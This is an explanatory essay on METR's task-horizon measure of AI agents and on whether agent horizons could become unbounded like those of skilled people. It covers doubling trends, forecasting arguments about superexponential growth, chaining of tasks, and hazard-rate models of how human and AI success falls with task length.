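# Unbounded human task horizons as an analogy for AI agents

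## What a task horizon measures and where people come into it

A task horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, counted in the time they take skilled people. An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing tasks that take skilled people two hours. An AI agent here is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, notes and a loop in which to act. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, published the measure in 2025. Forecasters commonly extend the trend, reasoning that horizons have doubled at a fairly regular pace and so may keep doubling.

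Another way of forecasting starts from people. A software firm that hires a programmer who does a good day's work will soon give that programmer a year-long project, such as replacing the billing system, without first testing them on projects that last a week, a month and a quarter. Managers assume that someone who can handle a day's work can handle a year's. If they are right about people, the same might be true of AI agents once the agents are competent enough at a day's work. Their horizons would then stop growing by steady doublings and exceed every length that matters in practice. How far the comparison holds depends partly on what a horizon is, and people play an unusual part in measuring it.

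### METR's method

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) begins with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The goal of one of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips.

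METR then paid people to attempt the tasks and timed them. These baseliners are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and the 2025 paper uses more than 800 of their attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives a single slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one baseliner takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

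The agents come next. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. Where a score was a matter of degree, Kwa and colleagues set a pass mark meant to represent human performance, so that every run ended up as a success or a failure. Finally they fitted a curve for each agent, relating its chance of success to the human time of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

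Here t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the fraction t/h is 1, and the formula gives one half whatever the value of b. Take an agent with a horizon of two hours, and let b be 1:

| Human time of the task | t/h | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.25 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 4 | 20% |
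| 40 hours | 20 | about 5% |
| 167 hours | 83.5 | about 1% |

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b), or 30 minutes for the agent in the table. Kwa and colleagues found that real agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b between roughly 0.77 and 1. At 99%, the example agent's horizon would be a little over a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

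An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success across two-hour tasks as a group, but its chance varies from task to task. METR looked at how GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Giving such an agent another try therefore helps less than the 50% figure might suggest.

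### Whose hours they are

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper had found a horizon of 110 minutes for the best model at the time and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. The pace depends somewhat on the tasks and the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision with 228 tasks, gave a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

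A horizon of 27 hours refers to tasks that would take a skilled person about three and a half working days. The agent's own running time doesn't count, so spending a week on a task that takes a person ten minutes would not give an agent a long horizon. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

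The quantity of work does not make a task long either. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. Its standard example of a long task is debugging a complex system where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The programmer's year on the billing system counts as a long task if decisions made in February limit what is possible in June, but not if it consists of two hundred unrelated one-day repairs.

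The hours also come from newcomers. Baseliners know their trade but have little or no experience with the particular project, and METR compares them with new hires or freelance contractors. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a handful of issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The sample was small, but if that ratio held generally, work that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take an insider about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

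A task's human time is calculated only from successful attempts, because someone who gives up after twenty minutes has not shown that the task takes twenty minutes. But leaving out the failures may make human times too low, since only about half of the baseliners' attempts on the longer task suites succeeded, and the people who finish may be the quick ones. A task that defeated most of those who tried it can end up with a modest human time because one person finished it in an afternoon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the failed attempts taken into account, and the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. An increase makes sense, because if the tasks take people longer than METR had supposed, an agent that solves them has a longer horizon.

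The longest tasks often have no measured human time. Of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 suite that METR rated at eight hours or more, only five had a human time from actual attempts, and the rest had estimates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of tasks across the whole suite use an expert's estimate instead of timed attempts. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that suite.

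So any one horizon is fairly uncertain. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is more reliable. It changed by less than 10% in every variation, as one would expect if the errors shift the horizons of old and new models in the same direction. But the doubling time could also be wrong if METR assigned its stronger baseliners to the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

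### Experts with a time limit, and the one-month mark

In an earlier proposal, *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) suggested replacing the single threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a scale based on how long human experts are given for a task. Ngo defined a "t-AGI" as a system that does better than most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each one. A one-hour AGI would have to outdo experts at problem sets, short articles and most of the separate tasks in white-collar jobs, such as diagnosing a patient. A one-day AGI would have to outdo them at tasks such as negotiating a business deal or developing a new app, and a one-month AGI at tasks such as founding a startup or writing a new operating system. Ngo expected a one-year AGI to beat people at basically everything, because even longer projects, such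 as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, almost always break down into parts that can be done without understanding the whole.

In a reply to a commenter, Ngo confirmed that the comparison is between what an AI can do in any amount of time and what people can do in a limited amount. METR's measure also times only the humans, but the two use human performance differently. To be a one-month AGI, a system must do better than experts do in a month, so the bar is low if the experts do badly. METR measures how long a task takes the people who complete it and then checks whether the agent completes it too, without comparing the agent to people's average performance.

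Kwa and colleagues' forecasts include a one-month horizon, which they set at 167 hours, the time a person works in a month. They give two reasons for choosing it. The first is Ngo's claim that a one-month AGI would surpass people at large software projects, startups and new scientific discoveries. They acknowledge that this applies only partly to their forecasts, because their tasks cover software and research, while Ngo's definition covers most cognitive work. The second reason is that a new hire takes about a month to learn the job and begin to be worth the salary, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up the background of a job as an employee does. If so, the gap between how long newcomers and insiders take on a task would matter much less.

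In 2025 Kwa and colleagues expected the trend to reach 167 hours between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, it would get there in a little under ten months, around September 2027. It would reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, roughly a year later. These dates assume that every doubling takes the same amount of time. If competent agents resemble the programmer, the later doublings should come faster, and past some point the trend line would no longer be useful for prediction.

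### Two senses of "unbounded"

Kwa and colleagues remark in passing that a future AGI "could technically have an infinite time horizon". This might mean two things, and the argument from people changes a good deal depending on which is meant.

In the absolute sense, a worker has an unbounded horizon if, beyond some length, success no longer falls as tasks get longer, provided that the worker gets time in proportion to the task, such as about a year for a year-long task. METR's formula cannot describe such a worker, because predicted success falls towards zero as t grows whenever h is finite and b is above zero. Nguyen and Fithian make the assumption of continued decline explicit in their definition of the horizon, which requires success to fall strictly as human time rises. An agent whose success levelled off at 70% would have no 50% horizon, because its success would never fall to 50%. An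 agent whose success levelled off at 30% would have a finite 50% horizon but still be unbounded in the absolute sense.

A flat stretch is plausible. When Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, they found that tasks between about two and thirty minutes long hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. But difficulty climbed again above thirty minutes, so a plateau over one range of lengths is weak evidence that success will hold up over the next.

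An agent's horizon is unbounded in the relative sense if the agent does at least as well as skilled people at every task length. This is close to being a t-AGI for every t. Suppose, with invented figures, that skilled people complete 90% of one-day projects, 60% of one-month projects and 20% of one-year projects, while an agent completes 95%, 65% and 25%. Suppose also that the agent stays ahead at all greater lengths as both rates fall towards zero. Its horizon is then unbounded in the relative sense but not in the absolute sense, because its success rate keeps falling and its 50% horizon is somewhere between a month and a year.

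A firm choosing between the agent and the programmer for the billing system needs only the relative sense to hold, since it can accept a risk of failure that it would take with any good hire. METR's horizons can't show whether the relative sense holds, because they leave out the people who failed. A horizon of 27 hours is compatible with most skilled people finishing such tasks or with most of them giving up.

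## The case that competent people have no limit on task length

*Beyond The Last Horizon*, a 2025 essay by the AI Futures Project, makes the fullest case for treating people's horizons as unlimited and expecting AI agents' horizons to follow. The group is a forecasting organization best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. The essay explains why the group expects horizons to grow faster than METR's trend line.

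The group argues that length is an odd measure of human ability. Nobody thinks dull people can write short books but only geniuses can write long ones, and teenagers regularly publish fan fiction longer than any Shakespeare play. Programmers good enough to write short programs can also write long ones, and poor programmers can write neither. The group says human intelligence "seems horizon-agnostic". Some people lose concentration after a few minutes, but the group thinks AI agents had a different problem in 2025. When Anthropic's model Claude played Pokémon, it spent hours in levels that a person finishes in minutes, forgetting where it was and getting stuck in loops.

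The book example is weaker than the Facebook one, because a large quantity of work does not by itself make a task long in METR's sense. A fan-fiction serial may consist of a few hundred short chapters, each written with little thought for the others. Mark Zuckerberg took Facebook from a dorm room to a global company over twenty years, and the group describes him as working on one stage at a time, first programming the website, then raising capital, then hiring. He had at most a vague idea of where this would lead. He tried to fit in new developments such as AI, and he regrouped when a plan went badly, as with the metaverse.

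On this account, Zuckerberg could do twenty-year projects with ordinary skills, such as coding and pitching to investors, and what the group calls meta-skills, which are learning new skills, combining them and working out which one is needed at the moment. He needed no special ability for long projects. Because the same meta-skills work for a project of any length, only the human lifespan limits a person's horizon, and immortal people could carry out plans lasting centuries. Facebook is one of the projects that worked, so it illustrates how a person can carry out a very long project but doesn't show how often people who try succeed.

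The group argues that people have these abilities and AI agents don't because of practice. Developers train models mostly on very short tasks because these are cheap to run and easy to grade. The essay's rough guess is that 90% of training is predicting the next piece of text and 9% is simple coding problems and short essays. By adulthood, people have written term papers, finished video games and kept up friendships. They also benefit from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, during which their ancestors had to find mates and avoid predators. People learn from far fewer examples than models do, and a company cannot easily make up the difference with more practice, since playing a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours.

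If this explanation is right, it limits the comparison. People can take on long projects because they, or their ancestors, have practised long tasks, so there is no particular reason to expect the same ability in an AI that has practised only short ones, however good it is at a day's work. The group accepts this and expects horizons to become unlimited once AI agents have picked up the meta-skills. It has given more than one argument that this will appear as accelerating growth in horizons.

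### The argument from definition

Kwa and colleagues give the simplest argument in an appendix. Suppose an AGI can complete every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 80% on each. No task is long enough to bring its success rate below 80%, so its 80% horizon is infinite. But a horizon that doubles at regular intervals is always finite. If anyone builds such an AI, horizons must at some point have grown superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

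The argument assumes that success never falls below 80%. An AI whose horizon is unbounded only in the relative sense doesn't meet that assumption. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) concede in a footnote to *Timelines Forecast*, the study behind the dates in *AI 2027*, that horizons as METR defines them may never become infinite.

The group has since turned to a definition that avoids the problem. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives what he considers the natural meaning of a horizon of length X: you would do better to hire a person for coding tasks that take people much longer than X, and to use the model for those that take people much less. An AI that outperforms people at every length has no such crossover point, so its horizon is unbounded in this relative sense, and steady doubling would never produce it.

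With that definition the argument is valid, but it implies little about the next few years. It gives no date and is compatible with decades of steady doubling followed by a sudden jump, a possibility Kokotajlo mentions. It could even be a reason to expect a longer wait. Someone who thought a one-month horizon was enough to automate programming could expect automation by late 2027 if the steady trend continued. If automation requires an unlimited horizon instead, the trend has much further to go.

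An infinite value may also result from the choice of measure. Suppose someone had rated chess programs by how long a grandmaster needed to think about each move to beat the best of them. That time would have risen for years and become infinite soon after 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, because no amount of thinking would have been enough to win. A direct measure of how well the programs played might not have jumped.

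Kokotajlo uses a thought experiment to make the conclusion feel closer. In it, an AI can do tasks that take professionals ten years, with nearly 100% reliability, but cannot do tasks that take them 160 years. The gap is four doublings, and it seems absurd that such a capable AI would need another year or two of progress to cross it.

It does seem absurd, but mostly because of the "nearly 100%". On METR's curve, with b equal to 1, an AI that completes 99% of ten-year tasks already has a 50% horizon of 990 years and would complete 86% of 160-year tasks, without anything needing to speed up. An AI that completes half of all ten-year tasks would complete only about 6% of the 160-year ones, and it is much less obvious that this AI must be close to doing them all.

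### The argument from skills

Kokotajlo also gives a reason why growth might speed up well before AI matches people. An agent that can only do tasks up to some length must lack some skill that longer tasks require. People have only a finite number of skills that AI agents lack, and most of those presumably matter even for fairly short tasks. Few skills are necessary for ten days of work but not for one day, compared with the number necessary for an hour but not for six minutes. Kokotajlo guesses that beyond around a few years, longer tasks require no additional skills.

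Some invented figures show how this produces acceleration. Suppose an agent needs 40 more skills to get from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks, 20 more to get to ten hours, 10 more to get to a hundred hours, and so on, with the number halving each time. If it learns ten skills a year, the first tenfold increase takes four years, the second takes two and the third takes one. However many increases there are, together they require no more than 80 skills and eight years.

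*Beyond The Last Horizon* makes the same point with a more extreme comparison. Going from a horizon of one second to one day takes about as many doublings (16 or 17) as going from one year to 100,000 years, but the AI Futures Project expects the first to require many more new skills. Other forecasters argue that staying coherent for a month, a year and ten years are such similar abilities that an AI would learn them in quick succession. For instance, a person needs no more memory at each step of a ten-year project than at each step of a one-year project.

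It is plausible that competent people have no limit on task length. Lifland and Jurkovic share this intuition. They think a two-month task is not much harder for humans than a one-month task, while the step from one day to two is larger. But they doubt that the same holds for AI, because models have so far solved tasks more through knowledge than through general reasoning. In 2025 they gave superexponential growth in AI task horizons a 40 to 45% probability, about the same as ordinary exponential growth.

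The argument works only if AI learns skills at a roughly constant rate, and the group's own account of why AI agents have horizons makes that doubtful. If agents struggle with long tasks because practising them takes a lot of time and resources, the skills peculiar to year-long projects should take the most time and resources to learn. A developer can run an hour-long exercise millions of times, but an agent might take months to attempt an eight-month exercise once, giving the developer a single result to learn from. The remaining skills could be few but slow to acquire. Lifland and Jurkovic also allow for this, giving a 10% chance that each doubling will take longer than the last, which could happen if every new task length requires a lot of training at that length.

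The other weakness is the assumption that an agent either has a skill or lacks it. The main skills that Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, lists in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, are noticing and correcting mistakes reliably, breaking down a problem, and telling whether an approach is working. All of these come in degrees. Suppose that an agent fails because it occasionally makes a serious mistake without noticing, and that its failure hazard, the chance of failing in the next stretch of work given no failure so far, is constant throughout a task. To double its horizon, the agent must halve that hazard, whether it is going from one hour to two or from one year to two. Neither doubling requires a new skill, and the later one is easier only if halving the hazard has become easier.

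The skills argument is stronger if agents fail at long tasks because they still lack a specific skill than if they are just a little too unreliable at what they can already do.

### The argument from chaining

A year-long project is usually a series of tasks that each take a few hours or days, with some time in between spent deciding what to do next. A programmer replacing a billing system might spend one week listing what the old system does, the next designing a database and the third moving over a few test customers. An AI agent with a one-week horizon could perhaps complete such a project if someone gave it each week's work in turn, along with its notes from earlier weeks.

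One objection is that an agent may be able to do every part of a project without knowing what the parts are. Someone who can lay bricks, fit pipes and install wiring may not know what a hospital needs or in what order to build it. Supporters of chaining reply that planning is itself a short task. A manager may divide a project into assignments in an afternoon, so an agent that can do other afternoon-length work should be able to do that too.

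But an afternoon of planning differs from an afternoon of coding because the manager draws on years of earlier projects, and a bad plan may look as good as a good one until June. Most of METR's tasks require little background and have results that a program can score immediately, so an agent's success at them is weak evidence that it can plan. Chaining also works best when the parts of a task are fairly independent, and the parts of METR's long tasks are not. In its debugging example, nobody could list the assignments in advance. Ngo's view of very long projects is more favorable to chaining, but someone still has to find the right way to divide the work.

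Even with a perfect plan, small failure rates add up. A 2,000-hour project consists of 50 forty-hour weeks. If one failed week ruins the project, the chances are as follows:

| Success in each week | Success over 50 weeks |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 1 in 70,000 |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

People succeed in far fewer than 99.9% of their working weeks. They still finish long projects because they can usually find a mistake and redo the work, so a bad week seldom ruins a project. Suppose an agent had an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt at a week's work, and always recognized a failure and tried again. It would finish 50 weeks of work in 62.5 weeks on average. If it couldn't notice and repair failures, its chance of completing all 50 weeks of work would be one in 70,000.

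Agents have become better at this. In a sample of failed runs that Kwa and colleagues examined, more than a third of the failures by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later OpenAI model. But trying again is less useful than the calculation assumes, because other models, like GPT-5, tend to get the same result each time they attempt a task. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of model-task pairs had the same result on every attempt, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. An agent might therefore get stuck in week 12 and stay stuck unless it can find a different way to do the work.

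Chaining looks most promising for tasks whose results are easy to check. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes how this works in software engineering (SWE). An agent writes tests, improves the program until it passes them, then improves the tests. A confused decision is rarely critical because a later round can correct it. On many other kinds of task, agents have trouble recognizing their own errors, so this loop helps much less.

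### Whether long tasks are getting easier

If long tasks need few skills that shorter ones don't, then beyond some length tasks should stop getting much harder for AI. In Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curve, difficulty for AI rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, except for a flat stretch between two and thirty minutes. Outside that stretch, each doubling in length adds about the same amount of difficulty, whether from one hour to two or from eight hours to sixteen. The skills argument would lead one to expect flattening at long lengths, but the curve has not shown it there so far.

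That is evidence against the easing having already begun, but weaker evidence against it coming later. The tasks take up to about 30 hours, while Kokotajlo expects the supply of new skills to run out at task lengths of a few years. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why longer tasks should continue the straight line, and say the curve could turn out unusually flat or steep. The evidence is also thin for the longest tasks, where METR (2026) had to rely mostly on estimated human times.

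Lifland expects that if agents are getting better at long work in particular, their success will fall less steeply as tasks get longer, which means a smaller b in METR's formula. On tasks sixteen times as long as its horizon, an agent succeeds about 6% of the time if b is 1, 20% if b is 0.5 and 33% if b is 0.25. If b reached zero, it would succeed half the time at every length. Lifland told AXRP that this flattening is "maybe not happening yet", though he thinks it will come before horizons become infinite.

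The clearest change is that the doubling time has roughly halved, to 3.6 months. *Beyond The Last Horizon* suggested that an early speed-up might be a sign of superexponential growth. By December 2025, Kokotajlo was leaning against that interpretation because other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to grow superexponentially. Companies had also greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. He doubted they could keep expanding it so quickly, so he expected growth to slow again. The 3.6-month figure is from November 2026, so the slowdown has not come yet, but the faster pace could still have causes unrelated to long tasks being easy.

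Redwood Research makes the bolder claim that progress at 50% reliability is already "well into the superexponential". It says this while discussing easily checked software tasks, where an agent can keep correcting itself and chaining should work first. The claim could be true of those tasks even if horizons for other work continue to grow at a steady pace.

### How much the forecasts depend on it

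From METR's 27 hours, steady doubling every 3.6 months takes about 22 months to reach a work-year, and the horizon never becomes infinite.

Now let each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 3.6 months, the second 3.24, the third about 2.9 and so on, so that n doublings take

3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 36 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

As n increases, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 36 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into three years.

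| Horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 9.5 months | 8.7 months |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 17 months |
| Ten work-years | 34 months | 23 months |
| 1,000 work-years | 58 months | 29 months |
| Every length | never | 36 months |

The two forecasts are less than a month apart when horizons reach a work-month, so they would be hard to tell apart even with accurate measurements over the next year. By the time the difference was clear, horizons would be far longer than METR can currently measure.

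The date in the last row is very sensitive to the 10% reduction, a value that Lifland and Jurkovic used in 2025 and that is largely a guess. The date for any other value is the length of the first doubling divided by the reduction, so 20% gives 18 months and 1% gives 30 years. With a 1% reduction, the work-year would still be about 22 months off, practically the same as with steady doubling. Lifland told AXRP that he now gives superexponential growth a 90% probability, but he was including very mild cases like this one.

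Whether growth is steady or accelerating also affects how much the forecast depends on the horizon AI needs. In 2025 Lifland's central estimate of the horizon required for superhuman coding was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, while Nikola Jurkovic, a METR researcher, put it at about six weeks. Raising the requirement from one work-year to 1,000 work-years adds three years to the forecast if growth is steady, but only one year if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

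The AI Futures Project's published dates have depended heavily on this assumption. With median settings, the horizon-based model behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential. The December 2025 model forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI that can take over all of a leading AI company's coding work. When Kokotajlo changed only the growth in his version of that model to exponential, the forecast moved five years later, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, brought it back to 2030. The doubling time therefore mattered almost as much as whether doubling would speed up. Both models tie horizons to the computing power and research that go into AI instead of to the calendar, so their dates also depend on how quickly those inputs grow.

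In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said that forecasting from horizons had "huge weaknesses". It said that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is, which leads to vastly different predictions, and that no one knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would do. The group switched to relying mostly on coding uplift, its term for how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. At that rate, reaching 20 would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Forecasts from horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat reassuring.

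The group's forecasts moved much more in November, for a different reason. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, drew on a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their new evidence is about the speed of AI research, and faster research would lengthen horizons sooner even if METR's trend is exactly right about how much harder a year-long task is than a month-long one.

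## The case that human horizons are finite or undefined

The people METR has timed do not appear to have unlimited horizons. Kwa and colleagues calculated their baseliners' 50% horizon the same way they did for AI agents, and it came to about an hour and a half. Taken literally, this means that public models, with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, can now handle tasks eighteen times as long as skilled professionals can.

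Kwa and colleagues think the human figure of 1.5 hours is artificially low, partly because of how they paid people. METR needed successful attempts, so it offered bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. A contractor who was stuck could often expect to earn more by making a quick guess, or by giving up and starting another task. Some baseliners also lacked the expertise a task needed. Others quit for reasons METR couldn't determine, possibly interruptions or boredom.

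The pay scheme is a good reason to discount the figure, but boredom and missing expertise are weaker reasons. METR wanted to leave out failures that have no counterpart in AI models. That makes sense for measuring how long a task is, but those failures count when measuring how long people can keep succeeding. A programmer who gets bored in the third month of replacing a billing system, or reaches a part they can't understand, has reached a real limit on the length of task they can complete.

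Baseliners also succeeded much less often on longer tasks. They succeeded in 95% of 249 attempts at tasks lasting seconds, and in about 62% of some 460 attempts at HCAST, a set of tasks that take people from a minute to 30 hours. The rate was often below 50% on the longer tasks. Some of the drop comes from how METR built the tests. Its own employees did the shortest tasks, and it discarded any task that more than one employee failed. On seven research tasks with an eight-hour limit, the pass mark was the average score of people who had worked for about eight hours, so some of them were bound to fall below it.

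Kwa and colleagues had expected a horizon of around eight hours, because METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours on each task. On what they call a natural interpretation, a person given x hours has a horizon of x hours. This makes sense if everyone would eventually finish, since about half of people would then complete a task that typically takes eight hours by an eight-hour cutoff. But if three in ten people would never finish, and half of the rest need more than eight hours, only 35% succeed by the cutoff, and the horizon is shorter than eight hours.

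On that interpretation, a person has no single horizon, because it depends on the time limit. Someone with unlimited time would have an unlimited horizon by definition, whether or not they would finish. To test the absolute sense of "unbounded", researchers would give people about eight hours for eight-hour tasks and about 80 for 80-hour tasks, then see whether fewer of them finish the longer ones. METR's data can't be used for this test, because the pay limit left people with less time relative to task length on the longest tasks.

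### What the human curve looks like

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that people's success falls off differently from that of AI agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant failure hazard for each minute that a person would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material, halving each time the task grows by the length of the agent's horizon, h:

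P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

If an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day of work has a 25% chance of completing two. This constant-risk model fit METR's results for AI agents roughly as well as METR's own model, with one fewer parameter to estimate.

People did much better than a constant hazard rate predicts. Their success rate was about 50% at 1.5 hours and still above 20% at 12 hours. With a half-life of 1.5 hours, it should have been 25% at three hours, 6% at six and 0.4% at twelve. Ord's paper gives 12.5% at six hours and 6.25% at twelve, but these figures are wrong, since six hours is four half-lives and twelve is eight. Correcting them strengthens Ord's point, because people's success rate at twelve hours was about fifty times the predicted rate, not about three times as the paper's figures imply.

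Ord offers two explanations. People may be better at fixing their mistakes, or the curve may combine people of different ability. Suppose half the baseliners have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of 12 hours. Together they complete 52% of tasks at 1.5 hours and 25% at 12 hours, close to what METR observed. No one's failure rate falls during a task in this example, but the weaker group completes almost no tasks longer than a few hours.

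Hamilton (2026) fitted the same data with a Weibull curve, a standard formula in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. It adds a number k, called the shape, to Ord's formula:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls over time when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out. Hamilton found that k was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. He interprets this to mean that people who understand a task well enough to survive the first few minutes rarely fail later, while models keep making random errors throughout.

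He compares this with a puzzle about cancer that Richard Peto observed. A blue whale has a thousand times as many cells as a person but doesn't get cancer at a thousand times the rate, probably because large, long-lived animals have evolved better ways of correcting errors. More powerful models had lower hazards overall, but Hamilton found no sign that the shape of their hazard curves was getting closer to that of people's.

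In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard because every model had a shape parameter significantly below 1. He added that a lower shape is not simply better. If two workers both have a 1.5-hour horizon, the one with a shape of 0.37 completes 79% of five-minute tasks and 22% of twelve-hour tasks, while the one with a shape of 0.6 completes 88% and 9%. The lower human shape therefore helps most on long tasks, which makes it the best statistical evidence that people have a special ability there.

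It is still far from evidence of an unbounded horizon. The table shows four curves that all pass through or near 50% at 1.5 hours. The logistic column uses METR's formula, with b set to 0.53 to give 22% success at 16 hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a reanalysis of the baseliner data, gives 22% as the value on METR's human curve at that length.

| Human time of the task | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.37 | Logistic | Two groups of people |
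|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| 6 hours | 6% | 31% | 32% | 35% |
| 12 hours | 0.4% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 167 hours (a work-month) | near zero | 2% | 7% | 0.003% |
| 2,000 hours (a work-year) | near zero | 0.005% | 2% | near zero |

Failure can become nearly certain even if the hazard keeps falling. With a shape of 0.37, the hazard falls by a factor of about 4.3 each time the worker gets ten times further into a task. But each stretch is ten times as long as the last, so it carries about 2.3 times as much total risk. For the success rate to level off above zero, the hazard would have to fall by more than a factor of ten for each tenfold increase in length.

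The table can't show that people's success falls to zero, because all four formulas make it do so. A curve that levelled off at 20% would look much the same at twelve hours. Nobody believes that professional programmers fail 98% of month-long assignments. Hamilton himself advises being agnostic about longer tasks. METR's formula fitted better for seven of the 14 models he tested, and the Weibull fitted better for the rest. The two formulas diverge most at extreme task lengths, where there is little data.

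METR's tasks also get harder as they get longer, and *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives this as a reason to distrust the intuition that people can handle work of any length. That intuition comes from jobs that are long because they have many fairly easy parts. If the difficulty of METR's tasks kept rising with their length, a month-long task might be more like proving a tricky theorem than like an ordinary month of programming. People could be poor at such tasks even if they can reliably complete a month of ordinary programming.

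### Outlasting the baseliners

If people succeed less often on longer tasks, an AI could have an unbounded horizon in the relative sense just by continuing to succeed more often than they do. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* estimates Kokotajlo's crossover point for each model as the task length at which its success curve meets the baseliners'. GPT-5 was more reliable than the baseliners on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon. The crossover point had been doubling every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

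The crossover point becomes infinite when a model is already ahead of people on short tasks and its success rate falls no more steeply than theirs as tasks get longer. The reanalysis projected that models would pass the baseliners at every length around September 2026. The date moved to April 2027 under the assumption that better-motivated people could complete 80% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. Its author warns that the evidence for an accelerating trend depends heavily on which models are included. The projection also extends the human curve far beyond the lengths that METR tested.

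As a rough calculation, suppose that an agent has the newer horizon of 27 hours and that b is 1. Compared with the logistic curve for people in the table, the agent stays ahead until tasks reach about 750 hours, where both succeed less than 4% of the time. People would still lead on year-long work, but both would rarely succeed at it. The comparison mixes two sets of tasks and very likely underrates people, so it is better evidence of how weak the measured human standard is than of who should replace the billing system.

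### Why the curve can't show what happens during a task

METR's curves cannot support the claim that people become less likely to fail as they continue a task. The curves compare different tasks, never the same task at two lengths, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves cannot show whether the hazard falls during a task.

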